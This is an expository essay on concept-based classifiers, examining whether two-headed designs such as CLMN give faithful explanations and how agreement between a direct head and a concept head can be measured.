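# Direct prediction alongside concept-based reasoning: can the explanations stay honest?

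## Concept-based models and the routes by which they reach a label

A concept-based model is a classifier that works with named properties of its input, called concepts, as well as the label. A concept might be "food was good" for a restaurant review or "bone spur" for a knee x-ray, and the model usually learns to detect it from examples that people have marked. An ordinary neural network turns its input into hundreds of unnamed numbers, then turns those into a label. A concept-based model can show something closer to a reason, such as "negative, because the room was loud and the meal was poor value." This is useful to doctors, lenders and anyone else who has to answer for a decision.

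The value of displaying a model's concepts depends on how they connect to its label, and designs that connect them differently can look identical on a screen. In some models, the label depends only on the concepts. In others, it also depends on unnamed information. In a third kind, the concepts produce a second label that appears alongside the official one but has no influence on it.

### From a review to a label

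A classifier might have to mark the review "The food was good, but the room was loud and the plate was not filling for the price" as positive or negative, using the concepts food, service, noise and price. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a real dataset of this kind, started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers marked food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and gave the whole review one to five stars.

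The design that ties label and concepts together most tightly is the concept bottleneck model, which owes its name and present form to Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. It has two parts. The first, *g*, maps the input *x* to a list of concept values, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). The second, *f*, maps that list to a label, so that the whole prediction is

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

For the review, let +1 stand for praise, −1 for a complaint and 0 for no mention. Then *g* should return food +1, service 0, noise −1 and price −1. Suppose *f* is a weighted sum that gives the label "positive" when the total is above zero, with invented weights of 1.0 for food, 1.0 for service, 0.5 for noise and 0.8 for price. The total is 1.0 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the label is "negative".

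That line of arithmetic is a derivation, a chain the model shows its user that leads from detected concepts to a label. Here it is also how the model reached the label, because the function *f* receives only four numbers. Two reviews with the same four values must get the same label, however different their wording, and a phrase in the text can only change the label by changing at least one of those values.

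This holds only from the concepts onward. The first part, *g*, is normally a deep network, and how it produced "noise −1" stays opaque. A person must also be able to follow *f*. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes two properties, whether a prediction rests only on quantities a person can interpret and whether the function that combines them is itself readable. Koh and colleagues' x-ray model has the first property but not the second, because its *f* is a small three-layer neural network.

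Koh and colleagues trained such models in three ways. An independent bottleneck fits *f* to the concept values that people assigned. A sequential bottleneck trains *g* first and then fits *f* to the values that *g* predicts. A joint bottleneck trains both parts at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the predicted concept values move away from the assigned ones when that reduces the label error.

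The bottleneck's effect on accuracy depends on the task. On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, the sequential and joint models predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than a standard network (a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the standard network misclassified 17.5 per cent, the joint bottleneck model 19.9 per cent and the other two bottleneck models about 24 per cent.

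### Changing a concept by hand

Suppose the reviewer had added "loud the way a good party is loud". A person who reads the derivation sees that "noise −1" is a mistake and changes the value to +1. The model runs *f* again on the corrected list, the total becomes 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the label becomes positive. This kind of correction, called an intervention, needs no retraining and leaves the text and *g* unchanged.

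Users can intervene on a concept to correct an error or to test whether the concept affects the label. If changing "noise" flips the label, the noise value mattered to this prediction, which the user could not have learned just from reading the list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats a model's response to interventions as the practical test of whether it uses its concepts or only outputs them.

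An intervention changes a number inside the model and leaves the review as it was. Abraham and colleagues instead had crowdworkers rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect differed and the rest stayed the same. In a toy example of theirs, a review with excellent lobster, excellent decor and a rude waiter gets four stars, and the same review with a friendly waiter gets five. Editing *ĉ* can reveal how a model's parts connect because it alters only what lies downstream of *ĉ*, whereas rewriting the text alters what every part receives.

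In Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiments, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But supplying true values made predictions slightly worse in a control model trained jointly with λ at 0.01, a setting that gave accuracy on the label far more weight than accuracy on the concepts. The model's label still depended only on the bottleneck, but the values there no longer matched their concept names well enough for a correct value to help. A strict bottleneck therefore ensures that the label is computed from those values, but it takes separate evidence to show that they represent the named concepts.

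### When the concepts leave something out

A second review is identical to the first except for a last sentence, "The view over the harbour makes up for all of it." Its author liked the place. None of the four concepts covers the view, so *g* returns the same four values and *f* returns the same label. The model must therefore mislabel one of the two reviews, and further training on these concepts cannot fix this.

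A strict bottleneck therefore assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this assumption as *y* ⊥ *x* | *c*, meaning that the label is independent of the input given the concepts. The knee x-rays come close to satisfying it, since radiologists use those same clinical concepts to assign the grade. Most tasks have no such list of concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete concept sets as the normal case because annotation is expensive and nobody can name in advance every concept a future task will need.

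In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used named attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals, but networks that went straight from input to label soon became more accurate than both. After concept-based models were revived in 2020, the pressure to match the accuracy of direct networks returned, and researchers responded by letting information beyond the named concepts reach the label. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports an early attempt that added unnamed dimensions to the bottleneck to capture a missing concept, but the dimensions did not capture it reliably. Agreement between the added dimension and the missing concept averaged 0.4 across training runs, with a spread of 0.4, on a measure where chance is 0.5. In some runs, the added dimension could also carry information about the named concepts.

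According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura (2022) introduced a bottleneck that mixes supervised and unsupervised concepts, and Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) introduced one that adds a residual stream. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) added a concept layer to an already trained network. Their "hybrid" version adds a path around that layer.

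The field has since grown quickly. Knab and colleagues' collection includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80 per cent of the work deals only with images, so there is comparatively little evidence on text, such as the restaurant reviews. They also find no standard protocol for checking that concept values mean what they should, and few studies in which real users try to use the explanations.

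### Four arrangements

A model can combine concepts and labels in many ways, but we only need to distinguish four arrangements to judge an explanation. In the table, *ψ*(*x*) is any unnamed information drawn from the input, *h*(*x*) is the model's full internal representation of the input, *d* is a function that turns this representation into a label, and *M* is a finished model that somebody wants to explain.

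| Arrangement | Formula | Official label | Must it respond to a changed concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*) | *ŷ* | Yes, wherever *f* gives that concept weight |
| Concepts plus side channel | *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*, *ψ*(*x*)) | *ŷ* | No; it may, depending on how *f* uses *ψ*(*x*) |
| Two heads | *ŷ*₁ = *d*(*h*(*x*)) and *ŷ*₂ = *f*(*ĉ*) | *ŷ*₁ | No; only *ŷ*₂ must |
| Surrogate | *s*(*ĉ*) ≈ *M*(*x*) | *M*(*x*) | No; only *s*(*ĉ*) must |

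"Respond" means that the score behind the label changes. In the strict bottleneck, correcting "noise" from −1 to +1 always adds 1.0 to the total, but the label flips only if the total was close enough to zero.

A side channel is any route by which information other than the named concepts reaches the label. Suppose the review model gains one unnamed number, with a value of −1 for this review and a weight of 2. The total is now −2.3. Correcting "noise" raises it to −1.3, so the label stays negative. The unnamed number may also reflect the word "loud", in which case the correction removes the complaint about noise from one input to *f* but not from the other. Koh and colleagues gave this as the drawback of adding a side channel, because nobody can cleanly change one concept when the side channel may carry the same concept implicitly.

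Debot and Marra show that a wide range of published designs fit a single formula,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) · *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *c*, *z*),

where *z* is the content of the side channel and the sum runs over all values of *c* and *z*. Their limiting case is instructive. Let *z* be a single number that already encodes the label, and let the last step be a plain weighted sum. Every weight is open to inspection and the model is accurate, yet the concepts play no part in the prediction.

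In a two-headed model, the direct head produces the official label from the full internal representation, while the concept head produces its own label from the concepts, together with the derivation. If someone corrects the value for "noise" in the review, the concept head's label changes from negative to positive, but the direct head's label stays the same because that head never received the value. Koh and colleagues tested a similar model, which learns to predict concepts and label side by side from a shared representation. It had the lowest error of all their models on the bird data, 16.2 per cent, but they left it out of their later experiments because it does not support interventions. Yang (2025), in *CLMN*, built a two-headed classifier for restaurant reviews whose direct head receives the concepts' internal representations alongside the text, so changing a concept can change the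 official label but is not guaranteed to.

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the outputs of a finished one. The broader technique is distillation, in which a compact "student" trains on the predictions of a larger "teacher". *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists interpretability among the reasons for doing it. Abraham and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts a review classifier's output from the concept values alone. They then change one concept in the regression and take the difference in its output as an estimate of that concept's effect on the classifier. This leaves the classifier untouched, so the estimate can be wrong, and they check it against the classifier's actual response to the rewritten reviews.

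*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) divides concept-based methods into those that use concepts to make the prediction and those that use them to analyse a model after training. A model with two fully separate heads does not fit neatly into either group. Its concepts are present from the start of training, as in a bottleneck model, but its concept-based derivation has no more influence on the official label than a surrogate's would. The connection is weaker in one respect, because a surrogate is trained to reproduce the finished model's outputs, including its mistakes, whereas a concept head that learns from the correct labels has no training signal that ties it to the direct head.

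### Faithful, plausible, honest

An explanation is faithful when it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible when people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two because an explanation can have either property without the other. People also confuse faithful explanations with sound arguments for the answer. Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), explicitly states that a correct justification of the label is independent of how the model reached it.

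Suppose the direct head of a two-headed model has learned that reviews containing "for the price" are mostly complaints, and labels the review negative on that basis. The concept head adds up food, noise and price, gets −0.3, and also outputs "negative". The user sees one label and a derivation that supports it. The derivation is convincing, and even a good argument about the restaurant, but it is not faithful to how the direct head chose the label. That head would also give a negative label to "More than we could eat for the price", a review whose concepts support a positive one.

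Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge would have been more likely to question a weak explanation. Even if users make better decisions with explanations than without them, that doesn't show the explanations are faithful. In another hypothetical case, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and their performance improves, although none of the highlights reflect how the system decided. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility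 for its own sake as an ethical problem.

"Honest" has no settled meaning in this literature. Here, a system's explanations count as honest if every explanation it gives is faithful and it marks every case where it has none. The system does not have to explain every label. For example, a review classifier that outputs "negative; the listed concepts do not account for this" is being honest about that review. A classifier that prints a derivation under every label is not honest if some of those derivations are unfaithful and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

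The definition requires knowledge about individual cases, which is hard to get. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful everywhere, and they warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified, whatever the model's design. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for whole models and tasks or for particular regions of the input, down to a single input. A user could learn from a task-wide average how often to expect a misleading derivation, but the system needs a measurement for each review to mark which derivations are misleading.

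## A model that predicts directly and also derives a label from concepts

The Concept Language Model Network (CLMN), Yang's two-headed classifier for restaurant reviews, has a concept head that derives a label using a logical rule. Yang recommends this "decoupled" design for healthcare and finance, where people want accurate predictions and reasons they can check. Whether the rule gives the actual reason for the official label depends on each head's inputs and on how training links the two heads.

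### The bottleneck that CLMN replaces

CLMN is a response to the strict text bottleneck in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). In that design, a pretrained language model encodes the review, and a further layer turns the encoding into concept values, each of which can be positive, negative or unknown. On CEBaB and a set of film reviews, ordinary language models with no bottleneck usually predicted the label best.

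Tan and colleagues tried to make up the loss by adding concepts. They showed ChatGPT the concepts that people had chosen, asked it what else matters in a review, and had it label the concepts in unannotated texts. For film reviews, it suggested adding the soundtrack. Yang's data come from the same kind of procedure. ChatGPT added concepts such as cleanliness and menu variety to CEBaB's original four, and labeled all of them in many Yelp reviews. Some of ChatGPT's labels are wrong, so Tan and colleagues also blended human-labeled and ChatGPT-labeled examples during training to limit the effect of the errors.

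Yang keeps the enlarged set of concepts but objects to the bottleneck, because forcing everything through the concepts discards information about the text. CLMN's official label no longer has to pass through them.

### From the text to the concept embeddings

CLMN encodes the review as a list of numbers, *h*. A concept layer then gives each concept three probabilities, for positive, negative and unknown. These are the values a person can read. In Yang's example, the phrases "food was good", "loud" and "not filling for the price" are the evidence for the food, noise and price values.

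The two heads work with something less readable, a concept embedding, which represents one concept by a list of numbers where a strict bottleneck would use a single number. The design comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. For each concept *i*, the model computes two lists from *h*. One, *c*ᵢ⁺, stands for the concept being true, and the other, *c*ᵢ⁻, for its being false. From the pair, the model estimates the probability *p*ᵢ that the concept is true, and then mixes the lists in that proportion:

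*e*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ *c*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) *c*ᵢ⁻.

Suppose the two lists for "food was good" are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and *p* is 0.9. The embedding is then (0.73, 0.27). If a person overrules the model and sets *p* to 0, the embedding becomes (0.1, 0.9).

Embeddings can carry more information than single numbers. Both lists depend on the whole encoded text, so two reviews with the same *p* for every concept can still have different embeddings. In CLMN, the embedding for "food" may differ between the review that praised the harbour view and the one that didn't, and either head can use the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see this extra capacity as an advantage because it helps a model stay accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete.

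No equation in Yang connects the readable table, which has three states for each concept, to the embedding, which has only two, true and false. A user who sees "service: unknown" therefore cannot work out how service enters the rest of the model.

### What the direct head receives

The direct head joins the encoded text and the embeddings of all *k* concepts into one long list and computes

*F* = ReLU(*W*[*h*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ] + *b*₁), *ŷ*₁ = *ω* · *F* + *b*₂,

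where *W*, *ω*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This head is therefore a predictor with a side channel, and the side channel is the entire encoded text. Yang describes the concept embeddings as a supplement to the text features. Training may give them large weights or weights close to zero, and the accuracy of the label would not reveal which.

As with any side channel, the official label may not change when a person corrects the value for "noise". During training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced some of their own model's predicted probabilities at random with the true values, so that the part of the model that predicts the label learned to react to corrections. Yang's training objective has no such step.

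### How the concept head scores a class

The concept head builds a rule from the same embeddings. For each class, two small neural networks, one for polarity and one for relevance, take each concept's embedding as input and return a number between 0 and 1. Yang interprets a polarity near 1 as the concept counting for the class and a polarity near 0 as it counting against the class. The relevance value represents how much the concept matters to that class in this review.

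Fuzzy logic, which extends ordinary logic to degrees of truth between 0 and 1, combines the two numbers. In the version used for CLMN's rules, "not *a*" is 1 − *a*, "*a* or *b*" is the larger of the two, and "*a* and *b*" is the smaller. The score for a class is

score = minimum over concepts of max(1 − polarity, relevance).

So the rule requires that each concept either does not favour the class or is relevant to it. The concept that meets this condition least well determines the score.

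The table shows this calculation for the class "positive" and the review that describes good food, a loud room and poor value. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Polarity | Relevance | 1 − polarity | Larger of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Service | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Price | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The smallest value in the final column is 0.5, so "positive" scores 0.5. If the same calculation for "negative" gives 0.7, the concept head outputs "negative", which is a sensible label for this review.

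However, the model derives that label in an odd way. Service has the lowest value in the final column, so it sets the score for "positive", even though the reviewer never mentioned it. The reviewer did complain about noise and price, but these have the highest values and so don't lower the score. If the value for service rose to 0.9, food would set the minimum at 0.7 and the two classes would tie.

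This result comes from the formula and would occur with many other numbers. A concept that counts strongly against a class has a polarity near 0, which puts its term near 1, so it cannot lower the score. A concept that favours the class but has little relevance has a term near 0 and can give the class a low score by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the names "polarity" and "relevance". Yang observes that unknown concepts tend to contribute less to the rules than definite ones such as food and noise, but the formula does not guarantee this.

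If the code follows the printed equation, training can still find values that lead to good labels. But a user who reads "noise: relevant, counts against" as the reason for a low score may be wrong even about what drove the concept head's output, let alone the direct head's.

### The Deep Concept Reasoner evaluates its rules on the concepts

Yang cites as an inspiration the Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, introduced for images, tables and molecules. It also has networks that read concept embeddings and return a polarity and a relevance. There, however, these numbers only determine what the rule is. The model then evaluates the rule on the concepts' predicted truth values:

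score = minimum over concepts of max(1 − relevance, match),

where "match" is the degree to which a concept's truth value agrees with its polarity.

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises bananas from the concepts soft, round and yellow. The networks mark "soft" as irrelevant, "round" as relevant with negative polarity, and "yellow" as relevant with positive polarity. Together these give the rule "a banana is yellow and not round". For a soft, yellow fruit that isn't round, "soft" contributes 1 because it is irrelevant, and the other two concepts each contribute 1 because they match, so the score is 1. If someone changes "round" to true and keeps the rule, its match drops to 0, and so does the score.

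In CLMN, the prediction that a concept is true affects the score only by changing the mix of numbers in that concept's embedding, from which the networks compute a new polarity and relevance. The rule itself contains no truth value, so correcting "noise" may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The rule also does not combine the readable values that CLMN shows its user, such as "noise: negative".

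The Deep Concept Reasoner also has no separate direct head, so its rule produces the official label and can help explain a mistake. Barbiero and colleagues describe an artificial dataset where the label should be 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. For one example, both concepts were false and the model correctly applied the rule to answer 0, but the dataset wrongly gave the label as 1. In another dataset, they traced wrong labels to concepts that the model had predicted wrongly. Someone could diagnose the concept head's errors in CLMN by reading its rules in the same way, but the direct head's errors come from a different calculation.

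Even so, the Deep Concept Reasoner's labels can depend on information other than its concepts' truth values. It generates a new rule for every input, and Debot and Marra classify that rule as a side channel because it depends on the embeddings. Two fruits with identical truth values can receive different rules and therefore different labels. Each rule would correctly describe the last step of the calculation but wouldn't explain why the networks produced that rule. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the rules for individual inputs may not together describe the model's overall behaviour exactly.

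Using its learned rules, the model reached 97.4 per cent accuracy at adding two handwritten digits, compared with 97.2 to 98.0 per cent for systems given the correct rules in advance. So a model can sometimes take its official label from a learned rule with little loss of accuracy, at least where the concepts completely determine the label, as two digits determine their sum.

### Three losses, none of which compares the heads

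Yang expects poor performance from the rules alone, since they don't make full use of the text, and for that reason takes the official label from the direct head. All parts of CLMN train together to minimise

total loss = *L*(direct) + 100 × *L*(concepts) + 10 × *L*(rule).

Each term is a cross-entropy loss, which is small when a model gives the correct answer a high probability. The direct loss compares the direct head's label with the true label. The concept loss compares the predicted concept values with the annotated ones. The rule loss compares the concept head's label with the true label.

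The paper gives two conflicting definitions of the rule loss. The passage on the concept head defines it as just described, but the text after the total loss gives it the same formula as the direct loss, which uses the direct head's output instead of the concept head's. Taken literally, the second definition would count the direct head's error eleven times and leave the polarity and relevance networks with no training signal. It is very likely a mistake, because in Yang's ablation (a set of runs that switch individual losses off) the concept head becomes reasonably accurate only when the rule loss has some weight.

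Under either definition, no loss term compares the two heads with each other. CLMN's concept head is trained on the true labels, whereas a surrogate would be trained on the direct head's outputs. When the direct head mislabels a training review, the rule loss still pushes the concept head towards the correct label, and so away from the output it is supposed to explain.

The two heads can agree because they learn from the same labels and share an encoder and a set of concept embeddings. Even when they agree, the derivation from concepts is not a record of how the direct head reached its prediction.

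### Results with four encoders

Yang tested CLMN with four text encoders. BERT and RoBERTa process a passage in both directions. Their architectures are similar, but RoBERTa was trained for longer and on larger batches. GPT-2 processes text from left to right. The LSTM, an older kind of network, processes text one word at a time. The table gives accuracies in per cent and the accuracy gap in percentage points.

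| Encoder | Encoder without CLMN | Direct head | Concept head | Accuracy gap | Concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.49 | 69.26 | 65.35 | 3.91 | 85.85 |
| RoBERTa | 71.21 | 71.56 | 64.68 | 6.88 | 87.52 |
| GPT-2 | 63.39 | 63.60 | 62.72 | 0.88 | 87.12 |
| LSTM | 47.54 | 47.19 | 38.08 | 9.11 | 75.65 |

The direct head stays within 0.35 points of the plain encoder in every row. Adding the concept machinery therefore barely reduces accuracy on the official label, which supports Yang's claim about accuracy, but it brings almost no improvement either. These figures are equally consistent with a direct head that makes good use of the concept embeddings and one that ignores them and relies on the text.

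Yang also claims that CLMN outperforms existing concept-based methods. But the results compare it only with plain encoders, so they don't show how it compares with Tan and colleagues' bottleneck on the same data. Yang reports one figure per model, without the variation across training runs, and differences of two or three tenths of a point may be chance.

None of these accuracies is close to 100%, partly because people can disagree about the star ratings that CEBaB uses as labels. Abraham and colleagues give the example of a text that calls a restaurant "extremely loud". Of five crowdworkers, three gave it one star, one gave it two and one gave it three. A model that predicts the majority rating matches only three of the five.

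Yang takes BERT's 3.91-point accuracy gap to suggest that "certain final labels cannot be fully explained through the identified concepts." On this reading, the direct head handles those cases, while the concept head still provides "explicit derivation pathways for most cases."

The other encoders complicate that reading. All of them use the same concepts, yet the gap ranges from 0.88 to 9.11 points, so it cannot depend on the concepts alone. RoBERTa detects concepts more accurately than BERT, but its concept head predicts fewer labels correctly. GPT-2's concept head is less accurate than BERT's or RoBERTa's, so its gap is the smallest mainly because its direct head is weak. The accuracy gap also compares only averages, so it does not show which reviews the two heads label differently.

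### The argument that the explanations are honest

Yang calls CLMN's explanations transparent and presents the design as a path to trustworthy AI, but does not argue that the explanations are honest in the sense defined earlier. The following is a reconstruction of what such an argument would need.

1. The two heads agree on most inputs.
2. Where they agree, the derivation is the reason for the official label.
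3. The concepts in the derivation mean what their names say.
4. Where the heads disagree, the system tells the user.

If all four hold, the system explains most of its labels, each explanation is faithful, and the user knows which labels have no explanation.

When the two heads agree more often, the classifier can explain more of its predictions, but the agreement doesn't make those explanations honest. A classifier whose heads agreed on one review in ten could still be honest if it withheld the derivation for the other nine, although few people would find it useful. Yang reports each head's accuracy but not how often the two give the same label. That rate has to be measured separately, because heads with similar accuracy can make mistakes on different reviews.

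The argument depends mostly on the claim that, when the heads agree, the derivation is the reason for the official label. CLMN's structure does not make this true, because the rule score never reaches the direct head. It is reasonable to conjecture that both heads probably respond to the same features of a review, since they receive the same concept embeddings and learn from the same labels. One can test this by changing the embeddings and observing the direct head's output, but Yang reports no such test. A direct head that had learned to treat "for the price" as a sign of a complaint would be consistent with Yang's accuracy table, even though it would agree with the concept head for a different reason.

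Yang's evidence that the concepts mean what their names say is the accuracy of the concept values, 85.85 per cent with BERT. That figure describes the readable values, some of which CLMN learned from ChatGPT's labels. The rule, however, works on the embeddings, and a model can predict "noise: negative" correctly while its noise embedding also carries information about the food or the view. Concept accuracy can therefore be high even when the derivation names the right concepts but relies on other information in their embeddings.

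Telling the user about disagreements would be the easiest condition to meet. The model produces both labels for every review, so a program can compare them without knowing the correct answer. Yang describes a system that outputs the direct head's label and keeps the concept head's reasoning beside it, but doesn't check whether the two labels match. Adding that check would take a few lines of code. It would catch a review that the direct head labels positive and the concept head labels negative, but miss every review where the heads give the same label for different reasons.

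## How the gap between the two outputs is measured

The argument that a two-headed model gives honest explanations starts from the claim that its heads agree on most inputs. The agreement rate is the share of inputs that both heads label the same way, and Yang does not report it for CLMN. With BERT as the encoder, the direct head is right on 69.26 per cent of reviews and the concept head on 65.35 per cent. These accuracies allow a wide range of agreement rates, so the gap of about 4 points between them does not show that the heads agree on about 96 per cent of reviews.

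### What the two accuracies allow

Let *r* be the percentage of reviews that both heads label correctly. The direct head alone is then right on 69.26 − *r* per cent, and the concept head alone on 65.35 − *r* per cent. The heads must disagree on all of these reviews, because one label is right and the other is wrong. That leaves

100 − *r* − (69.26 − *r*) − (65.35 − *r*) = *r* − 34.61

per cent that both heads get wrong. On those reviews, they may give the same wrong label or two different ones.

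The heads disagree least when they are right on as many of the same reviews as possible. Since *r* cannot exceed the concept head's accuracy, it is at most 65.35. At that value, the direct head alone is right on 3.91 per cent of reviews, and both heads are wrong on the remaining 30.74 per cent. If they always make the same mistake on those, they disagree on only 3.91 per cent of reviews.

At the other extreme, *r* cannot fall below 34.61, because the share that both heads get wrong cannot be negative. At that value, only the direct head is right on 34.65 per cent and only the concept head is right on 30.74 per cent, so they disagree on 65.39 per cent. This is the most they can disagree. Each extra point of *r* removes two points where exactly one head is right and adds one point where both are wrong, so disagreement falls by at least one point.

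Given Yang's accuracies, the two heads could therefore disagree on as few as one review in 26 or as many as nearly two in three. Yang's statement that the model gives derivations "for most cases" could be true, but the published figures guarantee agreement on only 34.61 per cent of reviews.

If the two heads have accuracies of *a* and *b* per cent, the percentage of inputs on which they disagree is at least the difference between *a* and *b*, and at most 200 − *a* − *b* or 100, whichever is smaller. GPT-2 has the smallest accuracy gap of Yang's four encoders, 0.88 points, yet its heads could disagree on up to 73.68 per cent of reviews, a higher maximum than BERT's. The two LSTM accuracies add up to less than 100, so with three or more possible labels those heads might never agree.

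### A worked example with 10,000 reviews

The invented counts below match BERT's two accuracies exactly.

| Outcome | Reviews | Do the labels match? |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads right | 6,000 | Yes |
| Only the direct head right | 926 | No |
| Only the concept head right | 535 | No |
| Both wrong, same label | 1,500 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different labels | 1,039 | No |

Of 10,000 reviews, the direct head labels 6,926 correctly and the concept head 6,535, an accuracy gap of 3.91 percentage points. The two heads give the same label on 7,500 reviews, so their agreement rate is 75 per cent.

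The accuracy gap understates how often the two heads disagree. Only the direct head is right on 926 reviews, and only the concept head is right on 535. These partly cancel, leaving an accuracy gap of 926 − 535 = 391 reviews. The heads also make different mistakes on 1,039 reviews, which don't affect the gap but do count as disagreements, for a total of 926 + 535 + 1,039 = 2,500. A system that printed a derivation under every official label would print one that leads to a different label for 2,500 reviews, more than six times the accuracy gap.

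The two heads can also agree and both be wrong. In this example, they agree on 1,500 wrong labels, and the user sees a supporting derivation for each. The direct head is right on 80 per cent of the reviews where the heads agree and on 37 per cent of those where they don't, so a disagreement here would also be a reason to doubt the official label. Whether that holds for a real classifier depends on its counts.

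Yang's ablation shows that a narrow accuracy gap proves little. In one run, Yang kept the loss that trains the concept head's label but switched off the loss that trains the concept values. The direct head reached 67.51 per cent and the concept head 67.32. This gap of 0.19 points is the narrowest in Yang's results, yet only 26.46 per cent of the concept values were correct. Yang says that without the concept loss "the consistency between the two types of predictions is relatively weak", but gives no figure for consistency.

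### When an accuracy difference is informative

An accuracy difference is more useful when the two predictors differ in a known and limited way. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) fit a simple linear classifier to the concept scores that a trained concept model displays. They subtract this classifier's accuracy from the model's and call the result the bypass gap. If the model is much more accurate than the classifier, its label probably depends on information that the displayed scores do not contain.

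They applied this to a concept embedding model, the design from which CLMN takes its embeddings, on photographs of 200 bird species. When every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, the model identified 76.91 per cent of birds and the linear classifier 69.68 per cent, a gap of 7.23 points. When each photograph had its own concept labels, the gap was 15.31 points. To check whether a linear classifier was too weak to use the scores well, they fitted another to the embeddings. It came within two points of the model's accuracy with shared labels and slightly exceeded it with individual labels. The information missing from the scores was therefore in the embeddings, and a linear classifier could extract it.

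Saralajew and colleagues also found bypass gaps of 3.61 and 1.04 points in a jointly trained bottleneck model, which predicts the label only from the concept scores. They note that the model's own label predictor was trained with the rest of the network, while their linear classifier was trained afterwards, and that this may account for part of the gap. So two predictors that use the same concept scores can differ by three or four points, about the size of CLMN's gap with BERT. Like CLMN's gap, the bypass gap is a difference between accuracies, so it doesn't show how often the two predictors disagree. Accuracies of 76.91 and 69.68 per cent are consistent with disagreement on anything from 7.23 to 53.41 per cent of photographs.

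### Agreement by class, and distance between probabilities

An overall agreement rate can be misleadingly high when one label is common. Suppose the direct head labels 900 of 1,000 reviews positive and 100 negative, while the concept head always outputs "positive". The two heads agree on 90 per cent of reviews, but a restaurant owner who asks why a review was labelled negative will never receive a derivation that leads to "negative". Calculating agreement separately for each label the direct head gives reveals the problem, because agreement is 100 per cent for positive reviews and zero for negative ones.

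Agreement rates also don't measure how sure each head is. Classifiers usually give each label a probability and output the most probable one, so one can compare the probabilities instead. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the direct head gives "positive" 0.55 and the concept head gives it 0.45, the labels differ, which lowers the agreement rate, but the distance is only 0.10. If the figures are 0.99 and 0.51, the labels match but the distance is 0.48.

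The distance is useful for finding reviews where the heads nearly disagree. It also changes smoothly as a model learns, so a training procedure can penalise it. For CLMN, though, one would first have to rescale the concept head's scores into probabilities, and the distance would depend on how one did this. In the earlier example, "positive" scored 0.5 and "negative" 0.7, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

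### Disabling the side channel

Comparing the heads' labels shows whether they match, but not how much the official label depends on information outside the concepts. Debot and Marra measure that dependence within a single model. They run it once as normal, which they call default mode, and once in bottleneck mode, where they replace the content of the side channel with a value that does not depend on the input. Any difference between one input and another can then reach the label only through the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs whose label stays the same:

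SIS = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*y*ₓ = *ȳ*ₓ],

where *y*ₓ is the label in default mode, *ȳ*ₓ is the label in bottleneck mode, and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 when they don't.

In the earlier review model with a side channel, the four concepts contributed −0.3 and the one unnamed number contributed −2, for a total of −2.3 and the label "negative". Suppose the unnamed number averages 0.2 over the training reviews. When this average replaces the number, it contributes 0.4 (0.2 times the weight of 2), and the total becomes 0.1. The label changes to "positive", so this review lowers the score.

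Whether the label flips depends on the value that replaces the side channel's output. If the average were 0, the total would be −0.3 and the label would stay negative. The SIS would then count the review as independent of the side channel, even though the side channel supplied most of the original total. The score only detects reliance strong enough to flip a label.

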